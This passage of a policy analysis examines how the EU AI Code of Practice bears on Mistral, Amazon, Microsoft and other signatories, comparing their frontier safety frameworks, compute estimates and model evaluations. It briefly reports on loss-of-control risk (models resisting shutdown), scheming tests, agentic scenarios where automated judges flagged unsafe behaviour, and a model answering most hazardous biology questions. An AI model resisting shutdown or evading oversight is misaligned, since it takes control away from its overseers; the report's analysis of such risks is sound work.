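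The hardware makes a lower classification for Large 3 plausible. Mistral trained it on 3,000 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, an older and slower chip. If each GPU performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the cluster would have needed about 96 days to reach the threshold.

Mistral could contest the label for Large 4 on the grounds that at least five Chinese open models beat the preview on a general capability index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. But that argument would be awkward because Mistral advertises the model as one of the strongest in the world for cybersecurity. Cyber offence is one of the Code's four compulsory risks, and Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier, according to news.at.

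Releasing the parameters doesn't help Mistral either. The Act exempts providers from some documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence, but the European Commission notes that this exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models. Large 4's licence also may not qualify, because anyone who wants to sell access to the model as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral.

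If the estimate is right, and if opening a paid preview counts as placing the model on the EU market, Mistral needed a confirmed Framework by 22 September 2026. Its Model Report was due by 6 October, unless the AI Office allowed the extra 15 business days.

### Developing a model and hosting one

Amazon and Microsoft sell access to many powerful models that they didn't make. Customers pick a model from an online catalogue, Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure Foundry, and run it on Amazon's or Microsoft's servers. Both catalogues offered Mistral Large 3 when it came out, as did IBM's watsonx, according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*. Lautier reports that Microsoft was also the first cloud company to offer Large 4.

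A model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable* (2025). Mistral is therefore the provider of Large 4 whichever cloud a customer uses, and Amazon, Microsoft and IBM don't become providers of Mistral's models by hosting them. In August 2026 Mistral itself began hosting GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to CNA's *France's Mistral launches AI model it says outperforms some Chinese rivals*. Hosting doesn't make Mistral responsible for a Model Report on GLM 5.3.

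A company can become a provider by modifying someone else's model, but only if the change is large. The Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company can't be expected to know or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP instead.

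Ordinary customisation, such as a bank adapting Large 4 to its own documents, falls far below this threshold. If Large 4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a company would have to use about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP modifying it to reach the threshold, which would take roughly 20 days on Mistral's entire cluster at the assumed rate.

Whether the safety chapter binds Amazon or Microsoft depends only on the models they develop themselves, not on how many systemic-risk models from other developers they host. If Amazon writes a Framework, it covers Amazon's own models. Other developers remain responsible for the far more capable models that its customers may be using on Bedrock.

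### Where the other signatories stand

The same formula also gives the number of tokens a model of a given size would need to reach the threshold. This works reasonably well for companies that build small models, because that number is often far more than they could plausibly have used.

Aleph Alpha's Pharia-1-LLM-7B has about 7 billion parameters, so it would have needed about 240 trillion training tokens, seven times as many as Large 4, to reach the compute threshold. The largest model in IBM's Granite 4.0 family, released in October 2025, has 32 billion parameters. Even if all of them were active for every token, which they aren't, IBM would have had to train it on 52 trillion tokens.

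Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, is harder to classify. Its Command A model has 111 billion parameters, so it would have reached the threshold if trained on about 15 trillion tokens, less than half the number for Large 4. Cohere released Command A before August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to comply for that model, however the model is classified. A newer model of similar size would have no grace period.

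Size is a much weaker reason to exclude Amazon's Nova models and Microsoft's MAI models, because both companies run enormous data centres. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief science officer, told Journal du Net that the largest competitors use between several hundred thousand and a million GPUs. At the rate assumed for Mistral's chips, 100,000 GPUs would reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over a day. Either company could therefore cross it easily if it chose to train a large model of its own. This is a reason to think the chapter could bind them, but it doesn't show whether they have trained a model that large.

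| Company | Own models considered | Evidence on the 10^25 FLOP threshold | Does the safety chapter bind it? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Large 4 | About 2 × 10^25 FLOP from hardware and training time | Probably yes | Fairly high |
| Amazon | Nova | Ample hardware; no compute estimate | Possibly | Low |
| Microsoft | MAI | Ample hardware; no compute estimate | Possibly | Low |
| IBM | Granite 4.0 | Would need at least 52 trillion tokens | Probably not | Medium |
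| Aleph Alpha | Pharia-1-LLM-7B | Would need about 240 trillion tokens | Probably not | Medium |
| Cohere | Command A | Would need about 15 trillion tokens | Unclear | Low |

Confidence for IBM and Aleph Alpha is only medium because either company can release a bigger model at any time, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Designation seems unlikely for models of this size, since larger rivals would be more obvious candidates.

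When Aleph Alpha signed the Code, it emphasized transparency and copyright. This fits the estimate, because a company that expected to have to give the AI Office a Framework would have had good reason to talk about safety too. Aleph Alpha did sign the safety chapter along with the others, but that isn't evidence against the estimate, since a company with no systemic-risk model loses almost nothing by signing it.

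Having a safety policy is different from having a duty to write one. Cohere was one of the twelve companies with a published frontier safety policy in METR's March 2025 survey, although it may have had no model above the threshold. Mistral had no public policy when it released a model that is probably above the threshold.

Mistral is the only later adopter that both lacked a policy and probably needs one. This weakens the case that the Code mattered most for later adopters, at least for severe risks.

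### What the other chapters asked of IBM and Aleph Alpha

The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all models above the general-purpose threshold, so they could still have changed something at IBM and Aleph Alpha.

In the transparency chapter, signatories promise to document each model, and the Code includes a Model Documentation Form for this. They make the relevant information available to businesses that build on the model, and to the AI Office and national authorities if they ask. They don't have to publish the form, so a company could have improved its documentation considerably without any outsider noticing.

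IBM may not have needed to do even this. It releases its Granite models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and the Act exempts open-source models without systemic risk from the documentation duties. In its guidelines, the European Commission groups the conditions for this exemption under the licence, the lack of monetisation, and the public availability of the parameters and of information on the model's architecture and use. The monetisation condition is the most likely to be a problem for IBM, which makes its money from selling AI services to businesses. If Granite qualifies, the transparency chapter required little or nothing new of IBM for those models.

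Aleph Alpha is less likely to benefit because it describes its code as source-available, which usually means that people can read the code but not use it freely. But it already had model cards and detailed documentation when it signed. A company with those can fill in the Commission's form mostly by copying existing information and finding whatever is missing.

The open-source exemption doesn't cover the copyright policy, and the Code's copyright chapter sets out what signatories should do:

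- collect only content that they can lawfully access when they crawl the web;
- respect machine-readable instructions from rights holders who don't want their work used;
- take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works;
- give rights holders a contact point and a way to complain.

These practical demands apply to a small German developer as much as to Google. A company without a contact point for complaints would have to create one, and outsiders could check that fairly easily by looking for the address and writing to it. The policy itself is harder to compare before and after, because the Code only encourages signatories to publish a summary.

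The Act itself requires the most visible new document, the public summary of training data, and the Commission supplied a template for it separately from the Code. IBM would have had to publish that summary for a new Granite model even if it had never signed the Code.

So the effect on IBM and Aleph Alpha is likely to be modest, perhaps some better internal records and a more formal process for copyright complaints. Neither chapter requires a company to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

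### Why transparency is a different measure

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose latest edition came out in December 2025, measures how open companies are about their models, which is different from how seriously they take the models' risks. It scores developers on a long list of indicators, each based on whether the company has disclosed a particular piece of information.

One indicator in the *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, covers whether a company discloses the five largest sources of data from its own products and services that went into building the model. The evidence for Mistral was a passage from its terms on data use, in which Mistral says it may train on feedback, material flagged by its moderation system, and conversations from free users and some paying ones who haven't opted out. Mistral scored 0 because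 the passage told users when Mistral might use their data but didn't name the largest sources for the model in question.

That strict standard is useful for customers, researchers and rights holders. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, made a similar complaint about Mistral Large 3. Mistral released the parameters but not the training data, and Liesenfeld argues that nobody can properly evaluate the model or test its compliance without documentation of that data.

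A company could answer every question about its training data and still have no plan for a model that turns out to be dangerous. IBM's February 2025 post, for example, was informative about training but did not specify a capability level at which IBM would add safeguards.

A lab can also lose points for transparency while doing much of what the safety chapter requires. For example, it might test thoroughly whether its models could help someone make biological weapons and restrict access when the results are worrying, but keep its training data secret for commercial reasons. A rise in IBM's or Aleph Alpha's transparency after August 2025 could therefore be evidence that the Code's other chapters worked, but it wouldn't show that either company had become better at managing severe risks.

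## Amazon and Microsoft before and after the Code

Amazon and Microsoft already had policies on severe risks when the Code came out, so any effect on those policies should appear as a revision. Microsoft published a second version in February 2026 and named the Code among its reasons. Amazon doesn't appear to have published a second version. It has tested a newer model more thoroughly than an older one, but it had promised more rigorous testing before the Code was final.

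### What the first versions promised

Amazon and Microsoft both published the first versions of their safety frameworks in February 2025. Both covered three risks: AI that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, AI that helps with cyberattacks, and AI that does expert work on its own. Amazon limited the third risk to AI research, while Microsoft defined it more broadly.

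Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework sets one threshold for each of three risks. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it could instruct a non-expert well enough to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, beyond what public research and tools already allow. It crosses the cyber threshold if someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking could use it to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. It crosses the third threshold if it could fully automate the research that produces dangerous models.

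Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) rates each model low, medium, high or critical on each risk. Microsoft promised not to release a model rated high or critical until safeguards lowered the rating to medium or low. If it couldn't lower the rating, it would pause development as well as release.

Microsoft's levels would require action sooner than Amazon's thresholds on at least two of the risks. A model reaches Microsoft's high level if it gives an expert meaningful help with a novel weapon, whereas Amazon's threshold covers only help given to non-experts. A model also reaches Microsoft's high level if it can do several days of general human work unaided. Amazon would wait until AI could replace human researchers entirely, a capability Microsoft would rate as critical.

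Amazon planned two rounds of testing, first to find the limits of what a model could do and then to check whether the safeguards held. The methods included benchmarks, attempts by specialists to misuse the model, and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model.

Microsoft screened models before testing them for specific dangers. It benchmarked general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, in any model that it expected to have "frontier capabilities" or that was pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the AI Act's threshold. It then assessed the three risks in more depth only for models that showed frontier capabilities.

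Microsoft defined a model as having frontier capabilities if it went significantly beyond the existing frontier in one ability or beat it in most abilities. A model that only matched the best rival could therefore skip the tests for weapons and hacking, even if that rival had proved dangerous. This matters because Microsoft's own models may trail those of the leading labs.

Amazon used three of its eight pages to describe security protections it already had, such as encrypted storage, hardware login tokens and two-person rules for changing code. Microsoft tied its security requirements to a model's risk rating. A high-rated model needed protection against most cybercrime groups and against insiders, with measures including encrypted parameters and simulated attacks by experts. Microsoft admitted that security for critical-rated models needed more work.

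The two companies also give the release decision to different people. When a model crosses a threshold at Amazon, the evaluation team informs the senior vice president for the model's development team, the chief security officer and a lawyer. Senior leadership then decides whether to release the model. At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the decision, and they have a less direct stake in launching the model.

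Neither company gave outsiders any say over release. Amazon thanked METR for feedback on its framework and promised to work with specialised firms and academics on testing. Microsoft said it would involve outside experts "as appropriate".

### Measured against the safety chapter

In the table below, "present" means that the company commits to roughly what the safety chapter requires. "Partial" means that the company covers part of the item or leaves much of it to its own discretion.

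| Item in the safety chapter | Amazon, February 2025 | Microsoft, February 2025 | Microsoft, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Present | Present | Present |
| Cyber offence | Present | Present | Present |
| Loss of control | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Harmful manipulation | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Acceptance criteria set in advance | Partial | Partial | Partial |
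| External evaluation | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Monitoring after release | Partial | Present | Present |
| Incident reporting | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Allocated responsibility | Partial | Partial | Partial |

Amazon's framework partly covers loss of control because its threshold for automated research would catch some of the capabilities involved. But Amazon worried mainly that automated research would speed up the creation of models useful for weapons or hacking, and it set no threshold for a model that resists being shut down. Microsoft's autonomy levels have the same gap.

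Both companies set acceptance criteria in advance, but most of them are hard to measure. Amazon's weapons and cyber thresholds depend on "material uplift" and Microsoft's on "meaningful uplift", and neither company says how large an improvement would meet its threshold. Microsoft's autonomy levels are more concrete because they refer to tasks that take a person an hour, a few hours or several days.

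The biggest difference is in monitoring. Amazon watches for abuse and promised to retest a released model before any major update. Microsoft promised to repeat its screening and its deeper assessment at least every six months, whether or not it had updated the model.

Both companies described ways to receive and handle incident reports, but neither promised in 2025 to report serious incidents to an authority. The Code's safety chapter requires such reporting and sets deadlines for it.

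Microsoft was closer to the chapter's provisions on responsibility because it placed its framework under board oversight and internal audit. Amazon did not mention either. Neither company said what staff or budget the people responsible would have.

### The study with 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* measured twelve companies' policies in much more detail. The researchers, all at SaferAI, scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

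A criterion scores 0% if the policy doesn't mention it, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for limited information, and up to 100% for fuller coverage. Wording such as "we may consider" gets less credit than "we will". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed every score.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
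| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
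| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

By this measure, Amazon and Microsoft were well behind Anthropic and OpenAI but almost level with Google DeepMind. Both did better than Google DeepMind on governance, where its policy relied heavily on phrases that leave the company free to decide later. At least on paper, then, the leading labs were not all clearly ahead of the later adopters.

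Anthropic's lead over the other companies was clearest in governance. Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive risk officer, while Microsoft scored 25% because it mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail. The median score was zero.

Microsoft's weakest area was identifying risks, where it tied for the lowest score. The researchers looked for scenarios showing how a model could lead to harm, and for open-ended testing that might reveal a risk nobody had listed. Microsoft's 2025 policy had little of either, and no company scored above 10% on open-ended testing.

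The study is limited evidence of how companies behave, because the researchers scored only their policies and left out model cards, research papers and actual tests. A company that tests carefully but writes vaguely therefore scores badly. A policy can also promise more than the company does. xAI promised in its policy to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. The criteria also check whether a process exists on paper, not whether it is any good, so a company could score well for having a threshold that is much too high.

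The researchers' own positions also matter. SaferAI helped G42 write its policy, which came third. Two of the researchers, Campos and Papadatos, spoke up for the Code, and the benchmark comes from earlier work led by Campos. The researchers published their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them.

The study can't show what the Code changed at Amazon or Microsoft, because it almost certainly scored the first version of both companies' policies. According to the study, its assessment closed before Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, the same month Microsoft revised its own. But the study describes its method as fixed, so scoring Microsoft's second version the same way would give a fairly good before-and-after comparison.

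### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) ends with a log of changes. Microsoft describes the new version as a one-year update following the completion of the Code, New York's RAISE Act and California's frontier AI law. It gives a general reason for some of the changes but doesn't say which of the three led to which change.

| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 | Reason in Microsoft's log |
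|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Three | Five, with loss of control and harmful manipulation added | None beyond the three laws |
| Models screened | Those expected to have frontier capabilities, or above 10^26 FLOP | Those covered by frontier AI laws, and heavily fine-tuned models | Matching the scope of regulations |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to the model's risks | Emerging industry standards |
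| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months | Regulatory obligations |

The two risks Microsoft added, loss of control and harmful manipulation, are the best evidence of the Code's influence. Microsoft defines the first as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the second as strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs at scale. Both definitions are very close to the Code's wording. With these additions, Microsoft covers all four of the Code's compulsory risks, the other two being weapons and cyber offence. It also kept advanced autonomy as a fifth risk.

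However, Microsoft set no levels for either new risk. It states in place of the table of levels that it is researching how to test for the risk before release and how much risk to accept. Its rule that a model must be at low or medium before release has no effect on these two risks because nobody has defined what high would be. For manipulation, Microsoft also cites its ban on using its services to manipulate people, but that ban applies to customers and doesn't address what a model is able to do.

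If Microsoft has a systemic-risk model, its public framework lacks the tiers the Code requires for two of the four compulsory risks. Microsoft may have included them in a version it gave only to the AI Office, and in February 2026 signatories were still in the first year, when incomplete work was treated leniently. Even so, the public document is what one would expect from a company that had read the Code's list of risks but didn't yet know how to measure two of them.

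The change in scope is less eye-catching but could matter more in practice. Suppose Microsoft trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and expected ordinary performance from it. Its training compute would have been too low to trigger automatic screening under the first version, but the second requires Microsoft to screen it because the AI Act presumes that it poses systemic risk.

Microsoft also screens models that it fine-tunes heavily, including other companies' models. Its cutoff for heavy fine-tuning, a third of the compute used to train the original model, matches the one in the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines apply whether or not a company signs the Code, so Microsoft would have had reason to make this change anyway.

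The second version is firmer in several other places:

- Microsoft now commits to risk modelling for each risk, with scenarios, types of attacker, and estimates of severity and likelihood.
- It lists open-ended testing among its ways of finding new risks.
- It states that it engages outside evaluators, and that experts independent of the development team decide when to involve them.
- It will report serious incidents to regulators and affected customers "as appropriate", though without deadlines.

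The first two address the area where the SaferAI researchers gave Microsoft its lowest score, and they match what the safety chapter requires in its commitments on identifying and analysing risk. The promise to bring in outsiders still leaves Microsoft a lot of discretion, because an outside review of Microsoft's own tests can count as third-party involvement.

Other promises became weaker. Microsoft had promised to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months, but now does so only if something material changes. It still screens models every six months, with an extra round after post-training (the later stages of training that shape how the model behaves). But screening measures only general ability, so it might not detect a new way of misusing an unchanged model.

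Microsoft also previously promised to discuss possible improvements to the framework every six months, and now promises to do so once a year. The Code requires a yearly check, so the legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary promise. People who only count new documents would miss this drawback of regulation. The change probably matters little, since even the old version didn't commit Microsoft to revising anything.

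Microsoft made two deletions that don't appear in the log, unless they fall under its last entry, "other edits and additions". It removed its definition of frontier capabilities, although a model still has to show them to qualify for the deeper assessment. This drops the odd requirement to beat the frontier, but leaves Microsoft to decide case by case which models qualify. Microsoft also removed a line about automatically monitoring models' written reasoning.

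Microsoft now promises to publish material revisions within 30 days. The Code doesn't require this, so the promise more likely comes from one of the American laws. The second version therefore reflects several laws, and the Code's influence seems strongest in which risks it covers and how it defines them.

It's harder to tell whether Microsoft's behaviour changed. The company promises to publish each model's evaluations and risk rating, but neither version of its framework contains results for a named model, so neither shows whether any MAI model went through the deeper assessment. The online summary of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists a new programme for frontier AI risks and partnerships with government institutes on evaluation. These may be real improvements, but the summary describes them too generally to trace them to the Code.

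### What Amazon tested

Amazon has published evaluation results for two of its models, one before the Code and one after it. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues published *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* on 7 July 2025, three days before the Code. They tested what was then Amazon's most capable model against all three thresholds and concluded that it was safe to release.

The biological test results were less reassuring than that conclusion suggests. Nemesys Insights, an outside evaluator, put 120 questions to Nova Premier, and three experts scored each answer. The model refused 17% of the questions, partly deflected another 18%, and answered the remaining 78 directly. Those 78 included 44 that the experts had marked as questions it should definitely not answer, which was 61% of all the questions with that marking.

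The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was necessary but not sufficient for crossing Amazon's threshold on biological threats. The study, which Nemesys acknowledged was limited and exploratory, didn't compare people using the model with people working without it.

To test the risk of cyberattacks, Amazon relied on its own security teams, who tried to use the model to write malware that evades detection and to find unknown flaws in open-source software. They judged that its guardrails worked well enough. This is weaker evidence of the model's underlying ability, because a guardrail that stops a tester may not stop a determined attacker.

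METR reviewed the tests of automated research. It re-scored Nova Premier's attempts at six machine-learning tasks and found that each solution either didn't work or performed well below the reference solutions. It agreed that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. But Amazon's content filters had been running during some of the other tests, so METR recommended repeating those with the filters off, in case they had hidden some of the model's abilities.

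Amazon also placed copies of its models in simulated projects designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. Automated judges flagged Nova Premier's behaviour for review in 56% of the scenarios, compared with 33% for the older Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed the flagged behaviour and found that none of it crossed a threshold.

Krishna, Memelli and colleagues published the second evaluation, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, on 27 January 2026. They applied the same three thresholds to a newer reasoning model. Nemesys ran a far larger weapons study this time, with nearly 800 participants. It again placed the model below the overall threshold, but found that the model meaningfully improved the technical side of planning a radiological attack.

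Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for related topics. This is the clearest case at either company of a test leading to a new safeguard. Krishna and colleagues don't date the study or the response, so it isn't clear whether Amazon acted before or after releasing the model.

In biology, the new model and Nova Premier both scored around 30% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, on which expert virologists with internet access average 22%. These scores were high enough to justify the expense of the study with human participants, though beating experts on such a test doesn't mean that a model can help a beginner make a weapon.

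The change was larger in cyber offence. Nova 2.0 Lite solved four of 40 hacking challenges without guidance and six with it, compared with one and three for Nova Premier. Amazon's testers also let Nova 2.0 Lite attack realistic practice networks, first on its own and then with human help, and concluded that it gave moderately skilled attackers no material advantage.

Krishna and colleagues describe the cyber threshold inconsistently. In one place, a model crosses it by enabling a non-expert to find and exploit valuable vulnerabilities. Elsewhere, the threshold refers to moderately skilled people, as in Amazon's framework. A model would have to be considerably more capable to help a non-expert succeed, so the wording affects how close a model is to the threshold. The result for Nova 2.0 Lite was probably clear enough that the wording made no difference.

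METR again agreed that the model hadn't crossed the research threshold. It relied mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon shared, and on information that ruled out Amazon having seriously underestimated the model. Amazon also told METR enough to set an upper bound on how long Amazon had used the model internally before release. This is useful because a model can cause problems inside a company before customers see it.

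Amazon's testing thus became more rigorous after the Code came out, at least on weapons. But the Code may not be the reason, because the Nova Premier report had already announced that evaluations would become progressively more rigorous for future models. Krishna and colleagues could have read the Code's drafts by then, but they attributed Amazon's duties to promises made at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The Nova 2.0 Lite report gives the same reason and mentions neither the Code nor any law.

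The second report's contents also suggest that the company was not rebuilding its public evaluations around the safety chapter. The report covers the same three risks as the first and has no section on harmful manipulation or on loss of control as a risk in itself, both of which the company would presumably have added otherwise.

### Reading Amazon's unchanged framework

Amazon promised in February 2025 to revisit its framework at least once a year and update it as necessary. It could have kept that promise in February 2026 by reviewing the document without changing it. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published three months after the company signed the Code, still used the framework to classify the risks of its Nova models. In August 2026, a product page from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, still advertised Nova as built on the framework's principles.

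There are at least three explanations for the lack of a public revision, and they have different implications for the Code's effect.

Amazon may have no systemic-risk model, in which case its old policy remains voluntary. Nova Premier may also fall under the grace period for older models, but Nova 2 can't, because Amazon introduced it in December 2025.

Amazon may instead have written a separate document for the AI Office. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Anthropic, for example, published a compliance framework in December 2025 while keeping its older policy. If Amazon did this, the Code would have changed a lot there, in ways that only the AI Office can judge.

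The least flattering explanation is that Amazon is covered and has done little. Nothing public rules this out, but it is a bit less likely because Amazon paid for a weapons study with nearly 800 participants, and a company that can do that could easily write two more sections of a policy.

Amazon probably couldn't avoid publishing a summary by claiming that Nova 2.0 Lite is "similarly safe or safer" than the older Nova Premier. Amazon has the inside knowledge the claim requires, and the models' biology scores are close. But Nova 2.0 Lite solved four times as many hacking challenges without guidance and scored 71% on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, compared with 66% for Nova Premier. Those differences don't look negligible, so Amazon would have to find a different reference model or argue that a summary isn't necessary.

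## Mistral: a signatory without a public framework

Mistral is the hardest test of the idea that the Code raised standards among later adopters, because it is the only one of them that started with no policy and probably needs one now. As of June 2026 it hadn't published a framework. The clearest change in its public conduct came in October, when it announced outside testing of Mistral Large 4 before releasing the model's parameters.

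### Two years after Seoul

In December 2025, a year and a half after the Seoul summit and about four months after signing the Code, Mistral was one of six companies on METR's list that had made the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework. It was the only European company of the six. It still had not published a framework on 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

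The Seoul commitments already contained part of what the safety chapter now requires. Companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to define them so that it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed them.

Mistral classifies Large 3, its flagship model until October 2026, as an ordinary general-purpose model. If that classification is right, the safety chapter probably didn't require Mistral to write a Framework during the Code's first year. The missing document therefore shows that signing the Code didn't prompt Mistral to keep its Seoul promise early, but it is much weaker evidence of how the Code affects a company once the safety chapter binds it.

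### How the index works

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the July 2026 edition of its index, it compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a 35-question survey.

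Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. The experts graded against absolute standards, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

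| Company | Score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | No |
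| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

Mistral came last in its first appearance in the index. Its exact rank probably doesn't mean much, because it scored only 0.14 below DeepSeek, less than half the gap between a D and a D+. The gap between Mistral and the leading labs is much harder to dismiss. Mistral got an F in five domains and a D- for information sharing.

The index doesn't cover Amazon, Microsoft, IBM or Aleph Alpha, so it can't show whether Mistral is typical of the later adopters. The institute chose companies mainly for the capability of their models, but it also wanted at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

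### The evidence on Mistral

For risk assessment, the institute's staff reviewed what Mistral had published about Large 3. They found no mention of outside testing before release, or of any tests for scheming, manipulation, automated AI research, or help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They also found no public programme that pays people to find ways around Mistral's safeguards.

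Mistral shares some of these blanks with its competitors. None of the nine companies had published a human uplift trial for its flagship model in the index, or an independent review of its safety evaluations. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also had nothing on any of the six risk-assessment indicators. But the leading labs and Meta had all published detailed tests of their flagship models, so Mistral had plenty of examples to follow.

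The entry on safety frameworks is even shorter. Mistral had no framework to describe, so the staff quoted parts of the Seoul commitments and noted that the excerpts were only for reference. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no framework either. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still got a D-, partly because reviewers credited them for having dedicated safety teams.

Signing the Code was one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and it counted in Mistral's favour. For another indicator, the staff found no public commitment by Mistral to notify governments of serious incidents. The safety chapter requires incident reporting, so a reporting procedure for Large 4 would add to Mistral's public practice.

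The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to tell from public evidence whether a company does little or discloses little. This is less of a problem for the benchmarks in the current harms domain, because outsiders tested the models directly. Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse on these benchmarks than the other companies. Models score better for resisting misuse and refusing when appropriate, among other things, so Mistral's preference for models that refuse less may partly explain its result.

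The index also covers company leaders' statements about extreme risks. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has said that warnings about them are often "distraction tactics", and that some large companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that shut out smaller rivals. He has also questioned the evidence that language models could help people make biological weapons. A company led by someone with these views was unlikely to publish a long policy on severe risks voluntarily, so Mistral is a good test of whether legal duties can get a company to publish one after persuasion has failed.

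Mensch does worry about something close to harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four compulsory risks. He thinks AI's influence on how people think and vote is the biggest danger in the near future. Yet Mistral hadn't published a manipulation test for Large 3 either. The Code could help here because it requires a measurable tier for a risk that Mensch already takes seriously.

The institute advised Mistral to publish a full safety framework and governance structure, engage seriously with existential safety and improve its benchmark results. Only the first recommendation closely matches the Code's safety chapter, and the Code doesn't always require publication.

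The grade doesn't measure compliance with the Code, so a company could follow the Code carefully and still get a mediocre grade. The institute gave reviewers the relevant parts of the Code as background and told them to use their own judgement. One sixth of the score is for existential safety, which the institute says leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address. Two indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the institute's 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Mistral did neither.

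### Mistral's reply

Mistral told AFP that the index was designed for closed models, whose developers don't share their code or how they trained them, and that it penalises open-weight models. Mistral argued that companies using an open-weight model decide how to configure and deploy it, and can build the safety controls their situation requires. It also said it complies with the AI Act.

The objection is reasonable for some of the indicators. One covers whether a company stops people from disabling a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, but preventing this is extremely hard once anyone can download the model. Another covers whether a company discloses its system prompts, but customers who run the model independently can write their own.

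Most of the 37 indicators have little to do with how a company distributes its models. Mistral could publish capability thresholds, test for dangerous abilities or set up a channel for whistleblowers while still offering its models for download. Meta and Nvidia have both released downloadable models, and METR listed frontier safety policies from both in December 2025.

AFP also pointed out that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish many open-weight models, and all three scored higher than Mistral. The four companies took four of the bottom five places, which could be because the method penalised open weights or because the companies did less about safety. A penalty on open weights can't by itself explain why Mistral came last of the four.

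Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that it had contacted Mistral many times and that the company hadn't even answered the questionnaire. Mistral could have used it to describe any unpublished tests. However, failing to answer probably wasn't decisive, because Alibaba Cloud didn't answer either and scored almost the same as Z.ai, which did.

Mistral's claim to comply with the AI Act could be true despite its F grade if Large 3 wasn't a systemic-risk model. Tegmark said he had expected more from Mistral because Europe has led on AI safety regulation, and the Future of Life Institute calls the contrast "European dissonance". But the Act's duties on severe risks depend on a company's models, not on where it is based. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had more to do under the safety chapter in its first year than Mistral did.

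### Large 4 and the case against refusals

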